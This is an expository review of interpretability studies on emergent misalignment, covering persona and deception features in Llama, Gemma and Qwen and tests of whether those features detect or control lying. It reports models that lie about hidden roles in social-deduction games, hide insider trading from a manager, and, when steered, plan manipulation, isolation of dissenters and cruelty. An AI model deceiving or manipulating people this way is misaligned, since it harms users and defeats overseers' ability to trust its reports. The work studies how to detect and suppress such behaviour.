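This feature would be hard to recognise from its Neuronpedia page. One automatic label is just "don", while another mentions violent, destructive or unethical actions. The token with the highest logit is "_updates", a fragment of computer code. People had to correct what the automatic tools missed, and a list of misaligned-persona features includes it as "Evil Persona".

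F16205, also in Llama, responds to texts about psychological manipulation and abusive relationships. When this feature was turned up during Llama's reply to a question about ruling the world, Llama took the role of the manipulator, planning to decide what people could read, isolate anyone who disobeyed and tell them it was for their own good. The feature also activates on educational texts that condemn abuse or help people recognise it, so it seems to represent manipulation regardless of who describes it or why.

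Something similar may apply to F129593 in Qwen, which responds to descriptions of cruelty and torture. In the published example, the steered output begins with a denial of any intention to harm anyone, then describes taking pleasure in other people's suffering. This supports the label, but because the output celebrates cruelty, it is not evidence that the feature represents cruelty as wrong.

The other selected features include ones for fraud, fictional villains and climate change denial. Llama feature F110281 responds to requests for nonsense and made the model recommend absurd rituals for earning money. The ten Llama features also include F127533, the feature for upcoming discriminatory quotations.

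### Removing the features, and the puzzle of good advice

Arditi and Chen tested the ten features together by setting them to zero at a single layer of each retrained model. They generated 64 replies to each of eight open-ended questions and had GPT-4o mini grade them. Removing the features substantially reduced misalignment while the replies stayed coherent. Some misalignment remained, probably because much of the change lies outside these features. Removing ten other features that had risen by a similar amount would show how specific the effect is to these ten.

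Arditi and Chen also trained the models on good medical advice, and many of the same features rose. The increases were usually smaller than after bad advice, but their size still surprised the researchers. They suggested, with very little confidence, that chat training strongly suppresses these features and any further training slightly weakens that suppression. Another possibility is that narrow training of any kind weakens what the model has learned about how an assistant should behave.

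OpenAI suggested that persona features could serve as an early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in their test. Those answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The size of the rise also separated all the misaligned GPT-4o models from the aligned ones. In a model like Llama, however, developers would first have to measure how much harmless training raises the feature, or ordinary medical training could trigger a false warning.

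### Three kinds of bad advice in four models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, dealt with this problem by comparing each badly trained model with one trained on good advice in the same subject. Changes that both kinds of training cause then cancel out. For each feature, the researchers averaged its activation over OpenAI's 44 test questions and computed

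$$\Delta_i = Z_i^{\text{bad}} - Z_i^{\text{good}}$$

The team studied the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with Arditi and Chen's dictionaries, Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope, and Gemma 3 27B with Gemma Scope 2. The bad advice contained subtle errors about medicine, law or security. To measure misalignment, the team generated 30 replies to each of eight questions. A reply counted as misaligned if GPT-4o mini scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

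Training on bad advice produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, compared with at most 0.4% after good advice. The team took the 200 features with the largest $\Delta_i$ in each subject and used their labels to pick about 30 candidates per model, favouring ones about jailbreaks, manipulation, harm and sarcasm. They used each candidate to steer models trained on good advice, again allowing at most 10% incoherent replies.

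| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Strongest feature | Misaligned replies with it turned up | Highest rate after bad training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 16410, harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 101487, moralising about gender roles | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 130649, propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
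| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 123426, ends justifying means | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The last column uses the paper's results for each subject. The paper's summary table gives lower maximums for Llama and Qwen, and using those would make Llama's best feature appear to have a stronger effect than training.

Feature 16410 in Gemma 3 is the closest open counterpart to OpenAI's toxic persona feature. It activates on attempts to turn the assistant into an evil or uncensored character. When the feature was turned up, Gemma called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, though it sometimes added that they were hypothetical. The strongest Gemma 2 features produced different kinds of misalignment, which a single misalignment score does not distinguish. One led to boasts about ruling the world, another to strict rules about gender, and a third to calls for collective action.

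Only 25 of the 126 candidates (20%) caused any misalignment. A feature's rise during bad training also did not predict how well it worked for steering.

Choosing features by their labels still helped. For comparison, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random features per model from the same lists of features with large changes. The chosen features' highest misalignment rates averaged 4.6% in Gemma 2, 2.2% in Llama and 3.3% in Qwen, compared with 0.06%, 0.06% and 0.2% for the random features. The comparison slightly favours the chosen features, because they tried extra steering strengths for promising ones. They report no comparison figure for Gemma 3, the model with the 62% result, perhaps because each steering run on it took three to five hours.

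Steering in the other direction reduced misalignment. Turning down Gemma 2's feature 91914, which is active on grand and often villainous declarations, brought the rate below 1% after all three kinds of bad training. But the features that cause the most misalignment don't always reduce it the most when turned down. Turning down feature 16410 in Gemma 3 lowered the rate from 35% to 5% after training on bad medical advice, but only from 25% to 16% after training on bad legal advice.

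Turning up features that bad training had weakened was just as effective. In Llama, turning up a feature for statements about the assistant's role reduced misalignment after training on bad medical advice from 22.9% to 1.7%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports a similar result in GPT-4o for an "assistant persona" feature, which is most active on the marker that opens the model's reply. Its activation fell more than any other feature's after training on bad advice, and turning it back up brought misalignment below 1%. Many of the weakened features in GPT-4o could repair a misaligned model when turned up, but turning them down in the original model caused little misalignment. Emergent misalignment thus seems to involve weakened assistant features as well as strengthened villain features.

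### What the matching features confirm

Three of the four Llama features that worked for Vetter and colleagues were among the ten that Arditi and Chen had picked.

| Llama feature | Arditi and Chen's ten | Responds to | Misaligned replies with it turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130649 | Yes | Grandiose praise and claims of superiority | 24.6% |
| 16205 | Yes | Manipulation and abusive relationships | 20.8% |
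| 77524 | No | Crude parody and mock seriousness | 9.2% |
| 87027 | Yes | Jailbreaks that ask for an evil character | 7.1% |

The evil persona feature, with the most dramatic published replies, had the smallest effect of the four.

The teams used different test questions, token positions and training data, yet all three shared features were among the 100 that rose most in every subject Vetter and colleagues tested. This is good evidence that the selection method is sound, though it is not fully independent, because Vetter's team knew the earlier results and looked for similar labels. One sarcasm feature in Qwen, 94077, also matches. The cruelty feature F129593 is not among the five that worked, but the paper lists only successful candidates, so the feature may never have been tested.

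Both teams used the same dictionary, so the match is little evidence that its directions are the right ones. If feature 16205 mixed manipulation with something unrelated, both teams would have found the same mixture. The dictionary's training data also included a little bad medical advice and insecure code, although Arditi and Chen found such features without that material, as long as the text included chats. The Gemma results are more independent in this respect, because Google DeepMind trained those dictionaries separately and they still contained villain and jailbreak features that control misalignment.

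There is also some evidence from another dictionary for Llama. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used Goodfire's dictionary for the Llama 3.1 8B chat model. They looked for features that cause misalignment when turned up in the original model and reduce it when turned down in a misaligned one (or the reverse, for features that bad training weakens). They then trained Llama on bad advice again, with a penalty whenever one of these features moved in the harmful direction. For a feature that bad training strengthens, the penalty on each token is

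$$\lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_i^{\text{new}} - f_i^{\text{original}}\big)^2$$

For example, if a feature's activation is 2 in the original model and 5 in the new one, the penalty is $9\lambda$. If the new activation is 1 instead, there is no penalty. On average across six kinds of bad training data, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, while the share of incoherent replies rose by 2.7 percentage points. The model still learned to give the narrow bad advice almost as well as it did without the penalty.

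Goodfire had removed harmful features from this dictionary before releasing it, so the remaining features were evidently enough to control much of the behaviour. However, Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose features by their effects rather than their meaning, so their result does not confirm that Llama has a villain or manipulation feature. Misalignment could also return with longer training, apparently because it then arose through other features or layers.

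### Does the model become a villain?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the persona explanation is wrong. Using each model's activations before retraining, they measured how close 822 test prompts were to the bad training data. Prompts closer to that data got more evil replies after retraining, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no such trend when they instead told a model to play an evil character. They also rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content, and misalignment fell by about half on average.

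These results count against the idea that bad training makes a model act like a villain in every conversation. They are compatible with villain features that become active mainly on prompts resembling the training data. If so, the features would help explain what kind of bad behaviour appears, and a prompt's distance from the training data would help predict which prompts produce it.

Li and colleagues also dispute that there is one general direction for misalignment. In Olmo, an open model, they computed one direction from training on bad medical advice and another from training on insecure code. The two were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of about −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. A direction computed from one dataset therefore may not repair a model trained on another.

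But two nearly perpendicular directions can still share a feature. If a feature had a cosine of 0.13 with each direction, about the highest value among the ten Llama features, it would add only $0.13 \times 0.13 \approx 0.017$ to the cosine between them. The directions' other components could easily mask such a small contribution. OpenAI's results are consistent with this. The toxic persona feature was active in all the misaligned models that Wang and colleagues examined, although insecure code and bad advice strengthened different mixtures of other features.

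### The web pages behind the features

If villain features exist before a model is trained on bad advice, they must come from its earlier training. To look for likely sources, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by the average activation of 23 features that cause misalignment. The developers have not published the four models' training text, so the documents came from an open collection and only illustrate the kind of text that could have produced the features.

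Many of the top-activating documents were about fictional villains, often on fan sites. Feature 16410 in Gemma 3 was the most clearly selective for them. Other features responded to coercion and domination, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who presented their violence as self-defence. Sarcasm features activated on mocking or cynical writing about almost any subject. Much of this text is not harmful, so filtering out every document that activates these features would also remove fiction, satire and victims' testimony.

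For three of the models, the team then took documents that strongly activated one of the model's features, turned them into replies to suitable questions, and trained the model on them. Llama and the two Gemma models became more incoherent than misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a Gemma 3 model that gave incoherent replies 32% of the time. When the team instead trained on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same documents, misalignment in the Gemma models reached about 10%, with few incoherent replies. Questions and answers based on random documents produced at most 4% misalignment in these models, so the content of the villain documents mattered.

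Wang and colleagues had seen a similar difference in GPT-4o. Training on flawed human-written answers and code did not strongly activate the toxic persona feature, and the misaligned replies came with a good deal of incoherence. Vetter and colleagues suggest that training on bad advice may connect a character the model already knows to its role as an assistant, and that questions and answers written by a language model could do this efficiently. They could not tell whether the format or the machine-written style was the important factor, because they had no human-written questions and answers with the same content.

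## Deception features tested while a model lies

The names of the villain and manipulation features in retrained models are justified partly by the features' effects on what the models did. The evidence is weaker for features that researchers choose because their labels mention deception. Several groups have tested whether such features activate when a model lies and whether steering with them makes the model more honest.

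### A game that rewards lying

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave language models a hidden role in a party game based on *Secret Hitler*. Three of the five players are Liberals and one is a Fascist. The model plays the fifth, the Fascist Leader, and its side wins immediately if the others elect it president. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the new president can pardon a liar. The model receives a prewritten transcript that stops in the sixth round, when it is a candidate and two players demand to know its side. One of them says that silence will count as an admission, and the model then writes its speech.

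All 38 models lied about their side at least once, but even a model that lies in only 20% of games would have an 89% chance of doing so in ten games. The researchers ran between 2 and 30 games per model. They gave no confidence intervals because there were too few games, and they call their findings preliminary. The prompt also tells the model to play "ruthlessly to win", so the game can't show how often models lie without such encouragement.

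Grok 3's reported lying rate of 20%, the lowest of any model tested, may reflect lost records rather than honesty. The rate counts lies in two of ten games, but according to a caption in the same paper, records of only two of those ten games survived the closure of an account.

### Mostly silent features in Gemma

DeLeeuw and colleagues ran a shortened game on a chat version of Gemma 2 to see what happened inside the model during these lies. They searched Gemma Scope's 16K dictionaries for labels with words such as "deception" and "falsehood".

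| Feature | Label | Activity during the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Mostly silent |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Mostly silent |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Mostly silent |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Mostly silent |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |

The four silent features were also inactive on selected texts from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its insider trading from a manager.

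A model may not use the same features to tell a lie as it uses to read about lies. A feature that learned to respond to reports of fraud or betrayal has no obvious reason to fire when the model falsely says "I am a Liberal", because nothing in that sentence suggests deception. If the two sets of features do differ, the labels on the features for reading about lies could correctly describe the texts that activate them and still be useless for detecting when the model lies.

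However, the full version of the rules mentions deception and lying several times, so a feature for the topic of deception should be active on the prompt even if it is inactive during the speech. The paper does not specify which tokens the researchers examined. If they included the prompt, the labels are probably wrong even as descriptions of a topic. Feature 5665, the only active one, is no easier to interpret. The rules repeatedly mention secret loyalties and hidden roles, so the feature may be responding to the subject of the game.

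A better test would make the model a Liberal in an otherwise identical game, so that the same claim to be a Liberal would be true. A feature that fires equally in both games responds to something other than the lie.

Other researchers would have trouble looking up these features, because the paper gives their numbers but not their layer. An appendix reports that features 14971, 1741 and 5665 were "consistently flagged". This may only mean that they kept turning up in the keyword search, but if it means that they were active during lies, the appendix contradicts the main text.

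### Turning deception features up and down in Llama

DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's dictionary, which they call "LlamaScope". It is unrelated to Llama Scope, the Fudan group's suite for the Llama 3.1 8B base model. To keep political bias out of the results, they renamed the political factions snails and slugs, with Llama as the leader of the slugs.

The researchers picked more than 100 features by hand, including ones for deception, dishonesty, scheming and identity, and moved each between −1 and +1, the ends of the scale on Goodfire's dashboard. Llama kept falsely claiming to be a snail, even when they set a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to either end. Steering with a feature for bananas could stop Llama from mentioning them, so the dashboard evidently worked.

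Only turning a deception feature down tests whether it is necessary for lying. Turning it up should, if anything, produce more lies, but the model already lies in nearly every game, so its lying rate can't rise much.

There were three exceptions:

- Turning three features down as far as possible at the same time occasionally prevented the lie, but the replies became badly incoherent.
- Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies.
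- Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" could make Llama lie in response to prompts that did not otherwise lead to lies.

The confessions came from a feature labeled as being about grammar, which nobody would find by searching for honesty. The feature about people falling for tricks had an effect that roughly fits its label, so the deception labels did not fail completely. DeLeeuw and colleagues point out that lying may depend on features the model needs to play the game at all. If so, some of the incoherent replies could come from successfully removing a feature involved in lying. Incoherent replies are poor evidence for this, though, because a strong enough push along any of many directions would break the model.

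### Insider trading and the subject-matter problem

The same paper reports better results when the researchers ignored labels and looked at many features together. They wrote 149 prompts that offered a model the chance to trade on inside information. They sorted the replies into trades, "helpful" replies that found a trade without making it, and refusals, a category that included everything else. For each feature in two Goodfire dictionaries, they computed

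$$D_i = \left|\,\bar f_i^{\,\text{trade}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{refusal}}\,\right|$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the feature's average activation on each group. On two-dimensional plots of the activations, trades and refusals formed visibly separate clusters for both the 8B and the 70B model.

The highest-ranked features in the 8B model concern quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, all of which relate to the subject and format of the task. A reply that makes a trade has to state what to buy and how much, so features for quantities and trade orders would separate it from a refusal even if the model represented nothing about right and wrong. The formula also favours features with large activations. A feature that averages 10 on trades and 9 on refusals ranks above one that averages 0.5 and 0, although the second might be the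 better detector.

The categories record whether the model traded, not whether it told the truth about it afterwards, so this doesn't test lying either. DeLeeuw and colleagues did not try the same aggregate method on the Secret Agenda game, so the difference between their two results could just as easily be due to the task as to the labels. In the 70B test, the dictionary may also not have fitted the model, because the paper's references list a dictionary trained on Llama 3.3 but a compressed copy of Llama 3.1.

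### Some labels work in another game

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that a few of Goodfire's labelled features detect deceivers. They had language models play a text version of the video game *Among Us*, in which two impostors try to kill five crewmates without being identified. The prompts explained the rules and roles but gave no examples of how to deceive.

The researchers used a set of factual questions with an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest, and picked the features that differed most between the two conditions. They then measured how well each feature distinguished impostors from crewmates in the game, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

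| Label of the Llama 3.3 70B feature | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud or deceptive behaviour | 0.675 |
| Deceptive or misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
| The assistant explaining that it cannot deceive | 0.526 |
| Four features for facts, transparency, humility and encouraging honesty | 0.500 each |
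| Contexts involving deception, lying or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

The four scores of exactly 0.500 are suspicious. AUROC counts a tie as half a success:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{impostor}} > s_{\text{crewmate}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{impostor}} = s_{\text{crewmate}})$$

If a feature never fires, every comparison is a tie and the score is exactly one half. These features probably never fired, like most of the deception features in Gemma. The score of 0.182 means that the feature was usually more active for crewmates, so a user who trusted its label would usually accuse crewmates instead of impostors. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it responds to people analysing deception, which crewmates do when they look for the impostor.

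The two good detectors conflict with the Gemma result, but they may work partly because of the set-up. An impostor's prompt identifies the model as an impostor and includes instructions to eliminate the crew, so a feature could separate the roles by responding to this text. The researchers acknowledge that their detectors might work for such uninteresting reasons. Impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust, and a feature that could distinguish these true statements from the same impostor's lies would be more convincing.

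Both studies found that weak steering left the impostors' behavior unchanged, while stronger steering made them produce nonsense. In one published example, Llama's output included "HONESTY IS THE BEST POLY" and a promise to be transparent, but no valid move. The feature seems to have made Llama write about honesty rather than act honestly.

### Asking Llama about its own experience

Steering had a much clearer effect in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, where Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B whether it was conscious. They used the same Goodfire dictionary and some of the same features, including "tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "acts of deception and dishonesty", along with others related to role-play.

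The researchers first told Llama to focus on its own focus and keep feeding its output back into its input. They then asked it to say honestly whether it was subjectively conscious at that moment. In each run, they steered with two to four deception features chosen at random. Llama said yes in 96% of 50 runs with the features turned down, and in 16% with them turned up.

Amplifying features for deception and role-play made Llama claim experience less often. Berg and colleagues argue that the claims should have become more frequent if Llama were only playing a part. They suggest that Llama may instead be playing a part when it denies experience, but they stress that the results are not direct evidence of consciousness.

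The argument depends on the features controlling honesty, as their labels suggest. To test this, the researchers ran the same steering on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Average truthfulness was 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up, and it was higher with them turned down in 28 of 29 categories. This is the best evidence that Goodfire's deception features affect whether Llama's answers are true, though a false answer can be a mistake rather than a lie. Without the unaltered model's score, it is also unclear whether turning the features down made Llama more truthful or turning them up just made it worse.

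The wording of the denials suggests a simpler explanation for the consciousness result. With the features turned up, Llama called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and described its words as a fabrication. The features could easily lead to such statements by bringing up the topic of deception, without making Llama less honest, because someone who talks about illusions when asked about consciousness will probably deny being conscious.

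Two checks count against other explanations. Without the self-focus prompt, Llama never claimed experience, whatever the feature settings, so turning the features down does not simply make it say yes. The steering also had little systematic effect on how Llama responded to requests for violent, sexual or other content that chat training discourages, so it does not seem to undo that training in general. But Berg and colleagues accept that developers train chat models to deny consciousness, and that their experiments can't fully rule out that the steering partly weakens this habit.

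Berg and colleagues asked a question whose true answer no one knows, so their experiment is a poor test of lying. The true answer is known in the Secret Agenda game, and the tactical deception feature failed there. The two results are compatible if steering can change an answer when little else pushes the model toward one, but can't overcome an instruction to win. Berg and colleagues also kept the steering strength between −0.6 and +0.6, where Goodfire's features are most stable, while DeLeeuw and colleagues went to the ends of the scale. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), which repeated some of Anthropic's basic experiments with the Fudan group's dictionaries, found that steering depends heavily on layer, strength and context.

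Goodfire withdrew its API in February 2026, so nobody can rerun either experiment in its original form. A replication would have to rebuild the steering from the dictionary's weights, and could then add random features and an unsteered model for comparison.

### Finding lie features without labels

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, avoided the problem of labels by looking for features that change when a model is told to lie. They used the Fudan group's Llama Scope for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma Scope for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The models judged whether statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" were true after an instruction to be honest, a neutral instruction, or an instruction to be deceptive and answer incorrectly. On simple statements, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% with the honest instruction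 to 10% with the deceptive one.

The honest and neutral instructions produced nearly the same feature activations in Llama, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 between their averages. The deceptive instruction produced clearly different activations, especially from layer 10 to layer 16. A few features responded mostly to one instruction. For example, one at layer 16 was active almost only under the honest instruction, and one at layer 32 mainly under the deceptive one.

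These features could represent the order to lie rather than the lie itself. The deceptive prompt contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", and it also changes the task to reversing the answer. A useful comparison would be an openly agreed game in which "True" means false and "False" means true, because the model would give the same reversed answers without deceiving anyone. Long and colleagues did not steer with the features, so it is unknown whether changing them would make Llama answer truthfully.

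A detector could combine all the features and learn from examples which ones matter. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (*Beyond Liars' Bench*, 2026) tested this on Gemma 2 27B with a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 features. They trained simple classifiers on 1,000 examples from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. The "ceiling" columns give results for classifiers trained on the same kind of lie they were tested on. These classifiers used Gemma's activations after a follow-up question about whether its last response was deceptive.

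| Kind of lie | Raw activations | Features | Ceiling, raw | Ceiling, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading a user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

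Features and raw activations did about equally well, and both mostly failed on unfamiliar lies. The ceilings show that Gemma's activations contain information about whether it is lying. Classifiers that used the same follow-up question but were trained on the original training collection scored only 0.41 to 0.58, so the question does not explain the gap. The signs of lying evidently differ between kinds of lies, so this dictionary may not contain a single feature for lying in general.

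*Among Us* reports a more encouraging result for raw activations. In Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, a classifier trained on a separate set of honest and dishonest texts reached an AUROC of 0.99 for deception in the game. It may have carried over so well because both the training texts and the game involve fairly open dishonesty. Moustafa and colleagues found that denials of hazardous knowledge were the hardest lies to detect. Scores for these were well below 0.5, which means the classifier tended to rate the lies as more honest than the true answers. A model that denies such knowledge may be both lying and refusing to help with something dangerous, and a classifier trained on ordinary fabrications has no similar examples in its training data.

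## Whether features from base models persist in chat models

Many studies of harm, prejudice and refusal apply a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model to the chat version. The autoencoder might represent the chat model's activations poorly overall, or it might represent most of them well but miss the few features that concern cruelty or refusal.

### Reconstructing a chat model's activity

Researchers judge a reconstruction by two measures. Explained variance is the share of the variation in a model's activations that the reconstruction captures. The other measure is how well the model still works with it. Researchers put the reconstruction in place of the original vector, let the later layers carry on, and see how much worse the model predicts the next token. The loss $L$ is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The share of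 the loss recovered is

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when the experimenter replaces the vector with zeros.

In 2024, researchers compared the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B. They trained a dictionary on each version, using the same web text, and then tested it on the other version. The table gives the results for the chat models, also on web text.

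| Chat model | Dictionary learned from | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Base model | 126 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Chat model | 101 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base model | 18 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat model | 27 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Gemma 2B, first generation | Base model | 219 | 25.32% | −1,499% |
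| Gemma 2B, first generation | Chat model | 60 | 99.40% | 79.1% |

On Mistral, the two dictionaries look almost equally good by loss. The chat model's own loss was 1.70, and it rose to 1.80 with the base-trained dictionary and 1.78 with the chat-trained one. But percentages of loss recovered make a reconstruction look better than it is, because they are measured against the loss with the vector set to zero. For Mistral, that loss was 10.37, the same as if the model gave all of its 32,000 tokens equal probability. A reconstruction that raised the loss to 2.5 would therefore still recover 91%, although the model would typically give the correct token less than half of its former probability.

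The difference is clearer in explained variance. The base-trained dictionary left 39.1% of the variance in Mistral's activations unexplained, compared with 30.8% for the chat-trained one. On Qwen, the base-trained dictionary explained much less of the variance than the chat-trained one but recovered more of the loss, so the variance it missed evidently mattered little for predicting web text.

Transfer from the base model to the chat model failed only for Gemma, probably because the weights of its two versions differ unusually much. The explained variance was negative, which means the reconstruction was further from the true activations than a constant average would have been. This doesn't affect the early Gemma feature labelled as ethics in economic contexts, because its dictionary was trained on the chat model itself.

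These figures exclude the less than 1% of tokens on which activations are unusually large, mainly line breaks and the marker that opens a text. When the researchers included them, the base-trained dictionary explained only 32.2% of the variance in Mistral's chat model. They then trained the same dictionary a little further, on 5 million tokens of chat-model activity, and it explained 65.4%. A dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens explained 69.4%.

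Both dictionaries performed worse on conversations. On Mistral's replies to about 50 instructions, the base-trained dictionary explained 49.7% of the variance and the chat-trained one 54.4%. Both were trained only on web text, so conversations differed from the chat-trained dictionary's training data too.

### Tests of Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and newer dictionaries

Lieberum and colleagues ran a similar test when they released Gemma Scope. They had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 replies, then reconstructed its activations with dictionaries trained on the base model and dictionaries trained on the chat model. The base-trained dictionaries raised the loss almost as little as the chat-trained ones, so the first-generation failure did not recur. The gap in explained variance was again larger than the gap in loss.

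Their guess was that chat training mostly reweights features the base model already has, and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. A dictionary without the new features would then explain less variance but lose hardly any predictive power. The guess also fits the Mistral and Qwen results, but the test didn't identify any of the supposed new features.

Inserting reconstructions from the sparse autoencoder trained on the base model sometimes lowered the chat model's loss on users' messages. Chat training teaches a model to write good replies but doesn't train it to predict what users will type, so loss is a poor measure of the autoencoder's quality on these messages, where a harmful request would appear.

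He et al. tested Llama Scope on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. At layer 15, the 128K dictionary raised the loss by 0.090 in the chat model, compared with 0.162 in the base model. They warned against concluding that the dictionary suits the chat model better, since predictions in conversations may be less sensitive to small errors. The dictionaries for the other layers also transferred well, except for the last one. The comparison did not include a dictionary trained on the chat model, so it could not show what one trained on the base model misses.

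None of these comparisons separates the effect of the chat model from the effect of conversational text. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Feature Drift* and found that the unfamiliar text contributed more to the difficulty. They trained dictionaries on the base versions of six Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, at three depths in each. Giving the base model conversations instead of web text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and then switching to the chat model added another 2% to 3%.

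Qwen2.5 hardly deteriorated, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in its base models' training text. Overall, the base-trained dictionaries did about 9% worse than dictionaries trained on the chat models and conversations. The chat-trained dictionaries were trained on only a quarter as many tokens, so the gap might be larger if both were trained on the same number.

### What a good average can hide

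None of these averages would reveal that a dictionary lacked a rare moral feature. Suppose that a feature for requests to hurt someone is active on one token in 10,000 and accounts for a fifth of the variance on those tokens. A dictionary without it would explain only 0.002 percentage points less of the overall variance. Even if the feature's absence raised the loss by 2 on each of those tokens, a severe increase, the average loss would rise by only 0.0002, a hundredth of the gap between the two Mistral dictionaries.

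Refusal is particularly easy to lose in this way because whether a chat model refuses is largely determined at the few formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. A dictionary could therefore reconstruct a thousand tokens of polite conversation well but reconstruct those few badly.

A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the same features are active. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks, including refusing harmful requests. Chopra then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same texts and compared their raw activations and their Gemma Scope 2 feature activations. The figures below are for the copy trained on 2,000 examples of harmful requests and refusals.

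| Layer | Cosine between raw activations | Cosine between feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.998 | 0.898 |
| 13 | 0.996 | 0.883 |
| 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Feature thresholds help explain the difference. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.98 are about a fifth of their length apart. A change of that size can push some features above their thresholds and others below, which matters because only a small set of features is active on any token. Training on logical reasoning further lowered the similarity of the features at layer 22, to 0.557.

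Chopra also concluded that safety training mainly affects early layers, because it altered 30 features at layer 7 and only ten at layer 22. But this difference comes from the method, which listed the ten most altered features for each unusual direction of change, and found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. A language model sorted the features by their labels and put only two of the 30 at layer 7 under safety, and none of the ten at layer 22. Someone who checked only features with labels about harm would have missed nearly all of these changes.

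The experiment started with a model that had already been trained for chat, so it does not compare a base model with a chat model. It does show that the similarity of raw activations is weak evidence about individual features.

### Looking for features that only the chat model has

Training one dictionary on the base model and another on the chat model, then looking for matches, can miss features that survive, because dictionaries vary a great deal by chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares dictionaries for the same part of Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 features in each, they had only 30% in common. A chat model may therefore still have a cruelty feature that appears in the base dictionary but has no match in the chat dictionary.

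A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single dictionary for both models. It reads the two models' activations on the same token and gives each feature one activation, but two decoder directions:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

If a feature helps to reconstruct both models, both of its directions should have substantial length. If the length of $d_i^{\text{base}}$ is close to zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. The Anthropic researchers who introduced the method found such "chat-only" features and thought these might be concepts the model learned during chat training.

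Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the original method greatly exaggerates how many of these features there are. It charges a sparsity penalty on the lengths of both directions:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\,\big(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

One consequence is that the penalty can erase a feature that is merely weaker in the base model. As a simplified example, take a feature with an activation of 1 that really contributes a length of $a$ to a model's activations. The crosscoder picks the length $n$ that minimises

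$$(a - n)^2 + \lambda n$$

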